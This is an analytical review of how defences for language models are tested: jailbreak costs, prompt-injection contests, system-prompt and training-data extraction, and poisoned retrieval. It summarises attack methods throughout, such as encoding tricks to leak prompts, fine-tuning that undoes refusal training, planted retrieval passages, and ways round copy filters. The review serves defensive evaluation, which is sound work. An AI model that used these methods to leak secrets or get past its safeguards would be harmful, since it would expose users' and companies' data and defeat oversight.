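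Counts of expert hours do not reflect the advantages the experts had. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and access to its monitoring models' reasoning. It also switched off some defences so that the team could test others separately. The hours also exclude machine time. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team using a program that sent thousands of automated prompts. An outsider with the same skills but without this help would probably need longer.

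AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so attackers can avoid the loss of ability that Cunningham and colleagues measured. AISI attributes the improvement between systems mainly to companies' spending on defences, since a model's general ability is a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. In data from a public contest on agents, scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in that resistance.

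*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, measures effort in money by estimating the cost of reliably jailbreaking each of four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Jailbreaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack the group ran, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Such a figure depends on which attacks the testers know. AISI, for example, succeeded against earlier versions of GPT-5.6 within hours.

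### Contests on prompt injection

UK AISI's data on agents came from a contest it held with the company Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Andy Zou and colleagues, describes how entrants competed for money to make agents break their developers' rules, for example by revealing one patient's medical records to another person. They made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios. AISI reports 62,000 successes, or about 3.4% of attempts.

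The 3.4% success rate per attempt makes the agents look safer than they were. When the researchers replayed selected attacks from the contest, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 tries. Even if the rate stayed at 3.4%, an attacker would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. The contest compared models rather than defences added to one model, so its results can't be used to rank filters or prompt guidelines.

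Microsoft's contest, described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), more closely resembled the office assistant case. Entrants sent messages to a simulated email assistant, trying to make it send an email that its user had not requested. The 839 participants produced 208,095 distinct attacks against several defences, including detectors and spotlighting.

An attack could fail at several points. In some scenarios the assistant first had to retrieve the attacker's message from among others. The text then had to get past any detector, and the model had to call the email tool with the right recipient and content. If the assistant retrieves half of the attackers' messages, the detector passes a fifth of those, and the model follows 30% of the ones that get through, only 3% of attacks succeed, even though the model follows 30% of the injections it reads. A defence tested in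 such a system appears to have stopped attacks that failed at retrieval, unless the organisers record each stage separately, as they did here.

### Contests to extract a secret

When a contest asks attackers to steal a secret, the organisers can judge success exactly, because an attacker either obtains the secret or does not. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a contest in which teams built defences to keep a chatbot from revealing a secret in its instructions, then attacked one another's defences.

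Of 163 registered teams, 39 submitted a total of 72 defences. The organisers accepted 44 of them after checking that the chatbot remained useful. In 137,063 chats, an average of about 3,100 per defence, 35 teams broke at least one defence, and every accepted defence was broken at least once. Many of these defences combined safety instructions with output filters, so layering did not protect them from attackers who had time to study them.

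Gandalf, an online game, asks players to obtain a password from a chatbot protected by various defences. Pfister and colleagues used it to collect 279,000 attacks and compared them with ordinary requests. Three strategies gave a better balance of security and usefulness: restricting the chatbot to a narrow task, combining several defences, and adapting to the user's behaviour, for example by blocking someone whose requests are repeatedly flagged. Unlike a filter that judges each request separately, an adaptive defence makes it harder for an attacker to keep trying, but it works less well if the attacker can open a new account for each attempt.

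It is easy to test whether a player has extracted a password, but passwords are a poor model for some other secrets, such as system prompts. The player must recover every character of the password, while the general content of a system prompt may be enough for a business competitor.

### Whether rising effort counts as effectiveness

There is a reasonable case for measuring defences by attack time, though Davies calls it a "pretty rough metric". Testers rate safes by how long they resist tools, because a burglar who needs an hour is more likely to give up or be caught. Likewise, most casual users will give up on a jailbreak that takes experts seven hours, and the company may notice their failed attempts. AISI adds that delay is useful in itself. If strong safeguards keep a dangerous ability away from most people for a year, governments and companies can use that year to prepare.

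The counterargument is that only the first attacker has to put in the effort of finding a universal jailbreak. Once it is published, others can copy it in minutes, as UK AISI's team did with the earlier of its two systems. If 1,000 people share a jailbreak that cost $14,000 to find, the cost is $14 each. The price of finding one can also fall suddenly. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. Davies expects attackers to keep improving whenever defenders do.

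Whether the effort needed to find a jailbreak counts as protection depends largely on whether the defender can fix the weakness afterwards. For a hosted model, it counts as long as the company finds and blocks jailbreaks faster than they spread. Anthropic now runs its bounty continuously, partly for this purpose. OpenAI reproduced the attacks that AISI had found on GPT-5.6 and blocked them before release, although AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. The developer of an open model cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak keeps working on them.

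Fixing a weakness also helps less when the first successful attack does the harm. The company with the office assistant can block an injected email after discovering it, but it cannot retrieve a contract that the assistant has already sent. In such cases, the effort an attack requires protects the company only if the attacker must make many attempts that the company can see, which an outsider can avoid by perfecting the email on his own copy of the assistant and then sending it once.

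Even the first success can be hard to identify. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had come from other models and the rest contained only general, publicly available information, Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. According to SecurityBrief UK, the industry has no common standard for the severity of a jailbreak, though Anthropic has proposed a scale. Without a common standard, two testers can record very different times to jailbreak the same model because one stops at the first forbidden sentence and the other at a complete set of detailed answers.

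## Tests of leaks from system prompts and training data

Testers who have the original text can easily spot an exact copy in an answer, but a copy that the model has reworded, encoded or slightly misspelt is harder to recognise. A defence that searches answers for secret text has the same difficulty, so a test and a defence that both look for exact copies can miss the same leaks.

### Three secrets in a system prompt

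Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code in an assistant's system prompt. Their attack program sent ten prompts a round for up to 500 rounds. After each round it revised the highest-scoring prompts, analysed the answers and tried some new approaches. All but one of the researchers use addresses at Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the other is at the University of Michigan.

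Code scored every answer. Each secret in an answer added 0.30 to its score, the assistant's name added 0.10, and each sequence of seven or more words copied from the system prompt added 0.05. A score of 0.9, the value of all three secrets, counted as critical. In the main runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the attacks and acted as the assistant, with its built-in safety filters off.

| Defence | First critical leak | Attacks sent by then |
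|---|---|---|
| None | By round 9 | Up to 90 |
| Input sanitisation | Round 39 | 390 |
| Security directives in the prompt | Round 49 | 490 |
| Delimiters around the user's text | Round 84 | 840 |
| Priority hierarchy written into the prompt | Round 247 | 2,470 |
| Rules at both ends of the prompt | Round 277 | 2,770 |
| Exact-match check of answers | None in 500 rounds | – |
| All of these defences together | None in 500 rounds | – |

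A short test would have missed most of these failures. With rules at both ends of the prompt, the worst score was 0.05 in the first 25 rounds but had reached 0.95 by round 277. Scores typically stayed near zero for many rounds, then jumped in a single round.

The ranking of the defences is uncertain, because the paper reports repeated runs only for the two configurations that checked answers. Input sanitisation and rules at both ends differed by a factor of seven, but two equally strong defences would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time if every round had the same chance of a breakthrough.

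Turning off Gemini's safety filters probably made little difference to the undefended assistant, which still revealed everything by round 10 with them on. GPT-5.4 also revealed everything by round 10, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst score, 0.9. But each model was attacked by a copy of itself, so Claude may have been a weaker attacker as well as a stronger defender. Deep and colleagues did not repeat the tests of the individual defences on the other models or with Gemini's filters on.

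### What the answer check could not see

The two configurations with an answer check leaked nothing in three runs each. The paper gives a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000. Deep and colleagues conclude that application code must enforce security, because the model under attack cannot be trusted to do so.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because the check blocks answers that contain text from the system prompt and the scorer looks for much the same text. A working check therefore removes nearly everything the scorer could count. An answer that gave away the secret in encoded form would pass the check but score zero. The attacking program builds on its highest-scoring attempts, so the scores did not steer it towards such answers.

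In its discussion of future work, the paper acknowledges that reworded and encoded leaks can escape both the check and the scorer. It proposes a second check based on meaning but does not test one. It also mentions attacks on other defences that inferred information from when the model refused. The secret never appeared in an answer, so searching the answer's text could not catch these attacks.

A further comparison removed the check from the layered configuration. Without it, 23 of 5,000 attacks produced a leak, but none scored above 0.10. A single secret scores 0.30, so no secret appeared in its original form. The leaks could have been as minor as the assistant's name. The comparison therefore shows that the check stops small leaks, but not that the layered configuration needed it to protect the three secrets.

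According to the paper, nobody had previously tested output filtering against attackers who adapt. But many of the defences that people broke in the 2024 SaTML contest included output filters.

Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) show in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* that models do produce altered copies. They wrote system prompts containing secrets, kept 46 that models would not reveal when asked directly, and requested the same text in 13 other formats. In four formats that disguise individual characters, GPT-4.1-mini leaked content from between 9% and 35% of the prompts. A search for exact strings would probably miss many of these leaks.

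Formats that arrange the text like a configuration file caused more leaks, with rates of up to 96% on the same model. These formats often leave the words intact, so a search for the exact text might catch the leaks. Sahu and colleagues did not test such a search, and their judge counted any fragment or paraphrase as a leak, so their results do not show how often a complete secret would have escaped.

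An exact-match check is still worth having because it stops a secret from leaving in its original form, however the attacker persuaded the model to reveal it. Searching for any wording from the system prompt could block more ordinary answers than searching for a random token. Deep and colleagues' results cover only attacks, so they don't include a false positive rate.

### Telling the model to keep its prompt secret

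Sahu and colleagues also had a reasoning model rewrite the system prompts. The new versions forbade revealing any part of the secret and said that this rule overrode any request from the user. The table gives the share of system prompts that leaked, calculated from their results for each format:

| Model | Average of 13 formats, before | Average, after | Worst format, before | Worst format, after |
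|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 39% | 15% | 96% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39% | 13% | 87% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27% | 3% | 63% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50% | 41% | 89% | 65% |

The rewriting helped every model in the table, but an attacker can try all 13 formats and use whichever works best. The attacks were also finalised before the rewriting. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) similarly reports that an instruction not to disclose the prompt weakened every attack, but notes that none of those attacks had been designed to get past a defence.

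Guidelines were less effective against a program that chose its approach based on earlier answers. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) planted known system prompts in four leading models and measured how similar in meaning the extracted text was to the original. The average similarity was 0.719 with no defence and 0.676 with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt. A much longer guideline describing the types of attack lowered it to 0.587. On Claude Opus 4.5, similarity was slightly higher with the simple instruction (0.616) than with no defence (0.600).

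These scores measure similarity of meaning, so the 18.4% reduction from the longer guideline does not mean that 18.4% less of the prompt leaked.

Zheng and colleagues also report extracting system prompts from all 41 commercial models they tried. They counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts gave similar answers, but a model can repeat the same wrong answer. Eleven of the 41 named the wrong developer, and six of those never gave the right one. Only 2% of the extractions were word for word, while 68% contained little more than the model's identity and general principles.

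Some of the other extractions were detailed, and the answers that the researchers could compare with a published prompt were close to it. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the similarity was 0.89. An exact-match check would miss such descriptions, though they may be enough for a competitor.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Leaks of training data are harder to test for because outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on. In 2021, Carlini and co-authors extracted about 600 memorised passages from GPT-2. They confirmed the matches by hand with web searches, which limited how many they could find.

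Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, automated the search. When the training data was secret, they compared outputs with nine terabytes of public text and counted a match only if at least 50 consecutive tokens were identical. They had found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens in recent news articles, apart from direct quotations, so they doubled that length to be safe.

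Every model tested repeated some training data. In ordinary language models, between 0.03% and 1.4% of output tokens were part of passages repeated from that data, and larger models in a family usually leaked more. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, seemed safer at 0.02%, but the researchers found an attack that pushed it out of its usual chat style and made it emit training data about 150 times as often. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, including personal details of dozens of people.

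The attack did not work on the other production models the researchers tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. A later version of the study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), added a second attack, which undoes a model's safety training by training the model further. The two attacks recovered thousands of training examples.

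Failure to extract a passage is weak evidence that a model has forgotten it. In the 2023 study, researchers generated several hundred billion tokens from GPT-Neo, a six-billion-parameter model, but recovered only about 35% of a set of passages that the model could complete when given their true beginnings.

### Recovering books from production models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They supplied a few opening words and, if the model continued correctly, repeatedly asked for more. They counted only near-exact passages with at least 100 matching words. For the first Harry Potter novel, the results were:

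| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Cost of continuing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, which limited the leak even after a successful jailbreak. Each row describes one run with settings chosen for that model, so the table does not rank the models' safety. Most experiments with copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. As expected, no extraction succeeded for a novel published after the models' training.

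Google's system also had a filter against reciting copyrighted text, and it sometimes returned an empty answer. Ahmed and colleagues got fewer empty answers by changing the request and its settings. They did not run Gemini without the filter, so their results do not show how much text the filter blocked.

Famous books are an easy target. The researchers mostly chose books that an earlier study had found to be highly memorised, and they knew the opening words. An email that appeared once in the training data would probably be much harder to recover, especially for someone who did not know how it began. These experiments show that production safeguards can fail badly, but they do not measure the risk to an ordinary person's data.

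### Refusal training can hide memorised text without removing it

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested Llama 3.1 405B before and after it was trained to follow instructions. They tested each version with or without training it to expand plot summaries into prose, and measured the percentage of a book's words that appeared in matching passages. The original version covered as much as 92% of a book, while the version trained to follow instructions covered 10.5 to 24.5%. After further training on novels by Haruki Murakami, coverage of other authors' books rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

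The same approach worked on commercial models. Before the extra training, GPT-4o reproduced no run longer than 26 words from any of 81 books. Afterwards, the three commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, and the longest run exceeded 460 words.

Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the coverage figures are invalid. Cooper worked on the book study with Ahmed and on both versions of the training-data study led by Nasr. The coverage measure counts matches of only five words, whereas researchers normally require about 37. It also pools 100 answers per excerpt, and the plot summaries in the requests reveal names, events and some of the original wording. The paper did not run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how much coverage arises without memorisation.

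A revised version of the paper supports much of this criticism. When the extra training used one author's books and the test used other authors' books, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Since average coverage was 48.5%, long runs made up roughly 3% of a typical book. But they made up 68.9% of *Coraline* on GPT-4o, far too much to be due to chance. Cooper accepts that the longest runs are real extraction. The evidence therefore supports the claim that refusal training can leave memorised text in place, but not the claim that models reproduce most of a typical book.

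### Why blocking exact copies lets near copies through

A developer who holds the training data can stop a model from repeating it word for word. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that checks, before the model adds each token, whether that token would complete a ten-token run on a list drawn from the training data. If so, the model must choose another token.

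The model can then change one token and continue the memorised passage. It might write "&" for "and", misspell a word or alter the punctuation. In a 50-token passage, changing every tenth token would avoid all the forbidden runs and leave 45 tokens unchanged. A short telephone number could also appear in a new sentence without completing a forbidden ten-token run. Checking shorter runs would catch more of these cases but also block common phrases.

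In tests on GPT-Neo models, the filter made outputs much less similar to the training text on average, but some remained close copies. In a separate measurement without the filter, the researchers found up to twice as many memorised passages when they counted near copies as well as exact ones. They caution that their threshold for a near copy may misclassify some passages.

GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant, had a filter that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito and colleagues got around it with small changes of style, and the model sometimes made such changes without being asked to. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) put Llama 2's chance of copying one passage exactly at zero, but its chance of copying it with only slight changes at 86%.

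### Deduplication and unlearning

Deduplication removes repeated passages before training, because models memorise repeated text more readily. Nasr and colleagues' 2023 study included two sizes of Pythia, an open model, each trained with and without deduplication. The researchers generated a billion tokens from each version:

| Model | Memorised share of output | Different memorised passages |
|---|---|---|
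| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 |

The deduplicated models leaked slightly more on both measures. The researchers also projected how many passages further queries would reveal. Deduplication lowered this estimate by 5% for the smaller model and did not change it for the larger one. Deduplication did not make the models safe overall, but these figures are totals, so it may still have protected the passages that had appeared most often.

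Unlearning is further training meant to make a finished model forget chosen material. None of these extraction studies tested it. Book text returned after Liu and colleagues' extra training, so a model that has stopped repeating a passage may start again if it is trained further. This suggests that a good test of unlearning would need to include more training afterwards.

### Measured effects on each target

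These studies leave much of the data-extraction column empty:

| Defence | System prompts | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Input sanitisation | Delayed a critical leak in one run, in combination with a classifier | No test |
| Content filtering | Tested only in that combination | No test |
| Prompt guidelines | Reduced leaks under fixed attacks, but had a smaller effect or only delayed leaks when attackers adapted | No test |
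| Response monitoring | Stopped exact copies, with no test of altered ones | Stopped listed exact copies, but let some near copies through |
| Adversarial training | No test | No test, although ordinary refusal training reduced leaks until an attack or further training undid it |
| Retrieval safeguards | No test | No test |

The last row is empty because controls on retrieved documents cannot remove a system prompt already in the input or a passage the model has memorised. Deduplication and differential privacy act on memorisation, but they are not among the six defences, and only differential privacy provides a guarantee.

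Developers can prevent system prompts from leaking passwords and access tokens by storing these credentials elsewhere. Deep and colleagues recommend keeping them in separate services that the model can call without receiving the credentials. The office assistant could then open a database without having the token in its prompt, so no answer could reveal it. A company that rents its model has no comparable way to remove what the model memorised before the company began using it.

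## Tests of retrieval safeguards

Retrieval safeguards are meant to keep text that outsiders plant in the document collection, such as an email with a false delivery date, from influencing an office assistant's answers. They are also meant to keep private documents, such as the salary file, from leaking. A system can do one and fail at the other. For example, an assistant that ignores every planted passage may still reveal the salary file to anyone who asks. Tran and colleagues make a similar distinction between attacks that distort the answer and attacks that extract documents.

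### What 118 papers measured

Papers on retrieval safeguards often report "protection" but measure very different things. *Protection Is Not One Event*, an October 2026 survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues, therefore sorts papers by the outcome each one measured. They searched the literature up to July 2026, read 824 papers in full and kept 118 that tested a defence on a retrieval system. Two people from a team of 32 coded each paper, and they initially agreed on the main outcome for 90% of the 118.

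| Main outcome measured | Papers | Papers where an adaptive attacker recovered protected content |
|---|---|---|
| Protected wording in the answer | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| Names, telephone numbers and similar details in the answer | 6 | 2 (33%) |
| Documents rebuilt from stored vectors or the search index | 7 | 0 |
| A mathematical privacy bound, or a shift in the model's probabilities | 6 | 0 |
| Access to restricted documents | 26 | 1 (4%) |
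| Evidence that a system used a certain collection | 18 | 1 (6%) |
| Resistance to planted text, or correct tracing of sources | 47 | 0 |

The counts in the last column are calculated from the survey's percentages and its total of seven such papers. Only the 21 papers (17.8%) in the first three rows mainly measure whether content reaches an attacker. A paper in the last row may report an attack success rate of zero for a system that quotes its private sources in every answer.

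Readers can't reliably tell from a technique's name what its designers tested. Papers on techniques that rewrite retrieved passages fall into six of the seven outcome groups. A program given every technique in a paper predicted the paper's main outcome correctly 53% of the time, compared with 40% for always choosing the largest group.

Of the 118 papers, 108 report that their defence improved protection. In nearly all of them, the designers tested their own defence against attacks they had set up. Fifty-one papers allowed the attacker a single query, and only 11 let the attacker adapt over several queries.

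### Whether access control really resists adaptive attackers better

The gap between 38% for wording in answers and 4% for access control is based on small counts, three papers out of eight and one out of 26. The survey doesn't give the number of access-control papers that tried an adaptive attacker, but its totals suggest that at most five of the 26 did. This assumes that the seven papers with a recovery are all among the 11 that let attackers adapt, which leaves four other papers with adaptive attackers. Even if all four tested access control, adding the one access-control paper with a recovery gives five.

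On that assumption, adaptive attacks succeeded in at least one in five of the access-control papers that tested them, and in at least three in seven of the papers on wording. Much of the gap could therefore come from missing tests, but there are too few papers to tell how much.

Some real difference is also likely, because an attacker cannot extract a passage by rewording a request if the database never returns it. However, access-control papers usually count documents fetched or requests refused, and these counts would not show a fact leaking through a document the user was allowed to open.

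### Blocking copies without hiding the facts

Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment on 192 documents, half from Wikipedia and half from scientific papers. For each document, people wrote questions about three facts, which the researchers kept from the attacker. One defence was a guard that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. The attack program could send three queries in all and chose each one after seeing the earlier answers, refusals and removals. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on the 40 protected documents that the search had found:

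| Defence | Answers copying 20 tokens in a row | Hidden facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Guard | 0% | 48.3% |
| Guard and an instruction to summarise | 0% | 39.2% |
| Guard and access filter | 0% | 22.5% |

The guard stopped every long copy but only about a fifth of the leaked facts, and with 40 documents that reduction may be partly due to chance. The access filter helped more, but it could not stop every leak because the experiment's rules let users get answers from some documents they were not allowed to quote.

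With the guard in place, the attacker recovered 3.3% of the facts after one query, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after three, so a test with only one query would have missed most of this leakage.

The 48.3% figure depends on the source material and how answers were counted. The attacker recovered 62.7% of the facts from Wikipedia articles but 24.4% of those from scientific papers. Only exact answers counted, and in a check against human ratings, this way of counting caught only about half of the answers that leaked information. When people rated a separate sample, the guard cut the share of answers with substantial leaks from 33% to zero on Qwen3-8B, but only from 67% to 39% on Phi-4-14B. Each of these percentages is based on 18 answers.

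### What a similarity threshold costs

*The Good and The Bad* (2024), an early study of leaks from retrieval systems, tested a similarity threshold. According to Liu and colleagues, the threshold reduced copying but lowered the quality of ordinary answers, measured by ROUGE-L, from 0.39 to 0.13.

ROUGE-L compares an answer with a reference text by finding the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. In its usual form, the score is

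ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*)

where *L* is the length of that series and *m* and *n* are the lengths of the two texts. Suppose the reference is "The parcel will arrive on Thursday morning" and the assistant writes "The parcel should arrive Thursday". The shared series is "the parcel arrive Thursday", so the score is 2 × 4 / (7 + 5) = 0.67. For two texts of ten words each, a fall from 0.39 to 0.13 means going from about four shared words to about one. A correct answer in different words also scores badly, so the measure can overstate the damage.

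A high ROUGE-L score can indicate a good answer or a leak, depending on which text the answer is compared with. *Privacy-Aware Decoding* (2025) compares answers with the private documents and counts a leak when ROUGE-L exceeds a limit. If a paper reports only that a defence "reduced ROUGE-L", readers can't tell whether it protected the documents or made the answers worse.

*The Good and The Bad* also tested summarising each document before the main model read it. Summaries that reworded the documents cut leaks by about half when attackers sought any information in the collection, but did little against attackers who wanted particular information, probably because a summary written to suit the question tends to keep the detail the question asks for. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds such trade-offs common among privacy controls, which may also slow the system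 or make its searches worse.

### Errors prevented and errors introduced

Many later tests of planted text followed the method of *PoisonedRAG* (2024). The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then plants passages designed to appear in the search results and make the model repeat that answer. With five planted passages per question among 2.7 million genuine ones, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions, even though the attacker had no access to the search model's internals. Paraphrasing and perplexity filters were not enough to stop it.

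In *Prevented is Not Protected* (October 2026), Dahal and Xiong reused PoisonedRAG's passages as a fixed attack that did not adapt to any defence. They used 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document. For each question, they saved four answers: with and without the planted passages, each with and without a defence. One defence was an adapted version of TrustRAG, which removes groups of suspiciously similar passages and has the model compare the rest with what it already knows.

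With one planted passage on HotpotQA, TrustRAG stopped 20 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another 20 that had failed without it now succeeded. The attack success rate therefore stayed at 60%. Counting only the prevented attacks would make it look as if TrustRAG had cut successful attacks by a third.

The 60% was misleading because the scoring program counted any answer containing the attacker's words as a successful attack. Dahal and Xiong read the 40 changed answers and found that 16 of the 20 apparent preventions were genuine, but only six of the 20 apparent new successes were. In the other 14, the model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim, TrustRAG lowered the share that did from 35% to 11%.

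The choice of judge also changed the ranking of defences. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG did slightly worse than a keyword version of RobustRAG under word matching (46% against 42%, where lower is better), but much better under the model judge (7% against 20%). An instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence worsened results, raising endorsement on HotpotQA from 35% to 61%.

In a check of 95 answers, the model judge gave no definite verdict on 26. Its verdicts matched people's on 64 of the other 69. Vague answers may explain part of TrustRAG's low rate. On 200 harmless HotpotQA questions, the judge could not determine whether 147 of TrustRAG's answers were correct, compared with 80 without a defence.

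### When most of the retrieved passages are planted

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that look for odd patterns in the search scores of the five retrieved passages. The two best detectors caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage per HotpotQA question, but none of the 96 that used five. A single planted passage probably stands out from four genuine ones, whereas five planted passages resemble each other.

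TrustRAG showed the opposite pattern. When attack success was judged by word matching, it gave no net benefit against one planted passage but cut successes from 96 to 32 against five. This fits its method, which looks for groups of similar passages. A test with one planted passage would therefore favour the detectors over TrustRAG, and a test with five would reverse the ranking.

An attacker can make grouping harder by planting passages that differ from one another. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ShieldRAG* by choosing one of three attack methods at random for each planted document. Their attacker could add documents and knew in general how the system worked, but could not change the question or either model.

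The paper's own defence, ShieldRAG, first drops documents that share too few or suspiciously many words with the question. The model then answers from each remaining document separately. For each answer, the software runs a new search that excludes the documents already used. Finally, the model discards unsupported claims from the new evidence and combines the rest with its own knowledge. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with five mixed planted documents per question. MS MARCO is a collection of web search questions.

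| | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 88% | 64% | 66% |
| Attack success, RobustRAG | 84% | 58% | 56% |
| Attack success, TrustRAG | 21% | 13% | 14% |
| Attack success, ShieldRAG | 14% | 5% | 10% |
| Correct answers, ShieldRAG | 57% | 77% | 80% |
| Correct answers, model without any documents | 56% | 81% | 82% |

RobustRAG's poor result was expected, since its certificate covers only a limited number of planted passages. ShieldRAG had the lowest attack success rate on all three collections. But the last two rows show that, under this attack, the model did about as well with no documents at all. It could already answer most of the questions from its training, which ShieldRAG draws on. When ShieldRAG couldn't draw on that training, attack success on Natural Questions rose from 5% to 14%. These results may not apply to the office assistant,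 because models don't learn facts such as a supplier's delivery date in training. ShieldRAG also took 4.6 to 4.9 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

### Attackers who target the search

Combining keyword and vector search is a defence that needs far fewer resources. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, March 2026) tested it on 67,941 documents from a computer security forum. The attacker planted pairs of documents that work only together, and optimised them for vector search using the system's own search model or a close substitute. Vector search alone fetched both documents in 19 of 50 attacks (38%), while combined search fetched both in none.

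The 38% measures only retrieval of the planted documents. Thornton counted an attack as an overall success only if the search also seldom retrieved those documents for ordinary questions, where somebody might notice them. By that standard, three of 50 attacks succeeded against vector search and none against combined search, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither figure takes the model's response into account. In a separate test with the planted documents already in the input, attack success ranged from 47% of scenarios for GPT-5.3 to 93% for Llama 4.

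An attacker who only added keywords to the planted documents also failed. When the attacker optimised them for both kinds of search, the system fetched both documents every time, and between 20% and 44% of attacks succeeded overall. Thornton ran this test on only 2,000 documents, where planted text has less competition. Thornton gives no result for vector search alone under the same attack, so the test can't show how much combined search still helped.

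The attacker who targeted both searches did best when keyword search had 70% of the weight and worst when it had 30%. The 30% weight also stopped the simpler attack as completely as the 70% weight did. Thornton nevertheless advises giving keyword search at least half the weight, and did not measure how any of these weights affect ordinary searches.

Wei and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew ShieldRAG's search model and the limits of its word-overlap filter. After each rewrite of a planted document, the attacker saw the document's new filter score. Ten rewrites per question raised attack success on HotpotQA from 20% to 27%. The starting rate differs from the 14% above because this test used a different random draw of planted documents. The researchers did not test an attacker who sees the system's final answers, though anyone who can question the system would see them.

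| Test | What the attacker had | Adapted to the defence? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahal and Xiong | Ready-made PoisonedRAG passages | No | TrustRAG lowered endorsement from 35% to 11% with one passage on HotpotQA |
| Wei and colleagues, main test | Three attack methods and a general knowledge of the system | No | 5–14% attack success against ShieldRAG |
| Wei and colleagues, second test | The search model, the filter's limits and its scores | Yes, to the filter only | From 20% to 27% |
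| Thornton, main test | The search model or a substitute | No | Both documents fetched in 38% of attacks with vector search, 0% with combined search |
| Thornton, second test | The same, aimed at both searches | Yes | 20–44% overall success |

### Access rights in code and judgements by models

*Securing the Agent* (2026) found that in systems shared by several customers, searches without access checks returned another customer's data in 98 to 100% of probes. Its design checks access on the server during retrieval, so the model cannot skip the check.

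Many systems fetch the best matches first and check permissions afterwards. In one study that Liu and colleagues cite, this order exposed documents the user had no right to see in 86.1% of queries. Enforcing permissions inside the database reduced such leaks to zero in several studies, though the counts alone are sometimes weak evidence. In one case, leaks fell from two in 1,000 queries to none, but a second run would have shown no leaks about 13% of the time even if nothing had changed. The case for enforcing permissions this way rests on how the database applies them, and the test mainly checks for mistakes in the set-up.

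The rule depends on the documents being labelled correctly. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, correct labels kept every forbidden document from the model. When 12.5% of the labels were missing and the software treated unlabelled documents as open, the models copied long passages from between 9.4% and 12.5% of the forbidden documents. Treating unlabelled documents as closed brought copying back to zero but made answers to ordinary questions slightly worse.

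Using a model to decide access gives weaker results. One learned filter in the survey classified a user's access correctly in 85% of 389 queries, and a simple fixed filter did slightly better. Another learned filter detected 99% of confidential queries, but only 74% when the wording was vague, such as when users left out the project's name.

Newer models are better at establishing a right to information before reading it. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a November test of office agents, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed 86.1% of trials that required this. In most failures, it read the information too early. When given a general checklist, which is still only a prompt guideline, it passed every trial, although the test had just 12 such tasks.

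An access check in program code can therefore guarantee that a user without rights to the salary file won't get its text from the search, however the request is worded, provided that the labels are right and the check comes first. The guarantee doesn't cover documents the user may open. Only 16 of the 118 papers treat an authorised user as the attacker, and instructions injected through an email run with the rights of the employee whose assistant reads it. Access rights also don't show whether a permitted document is true.

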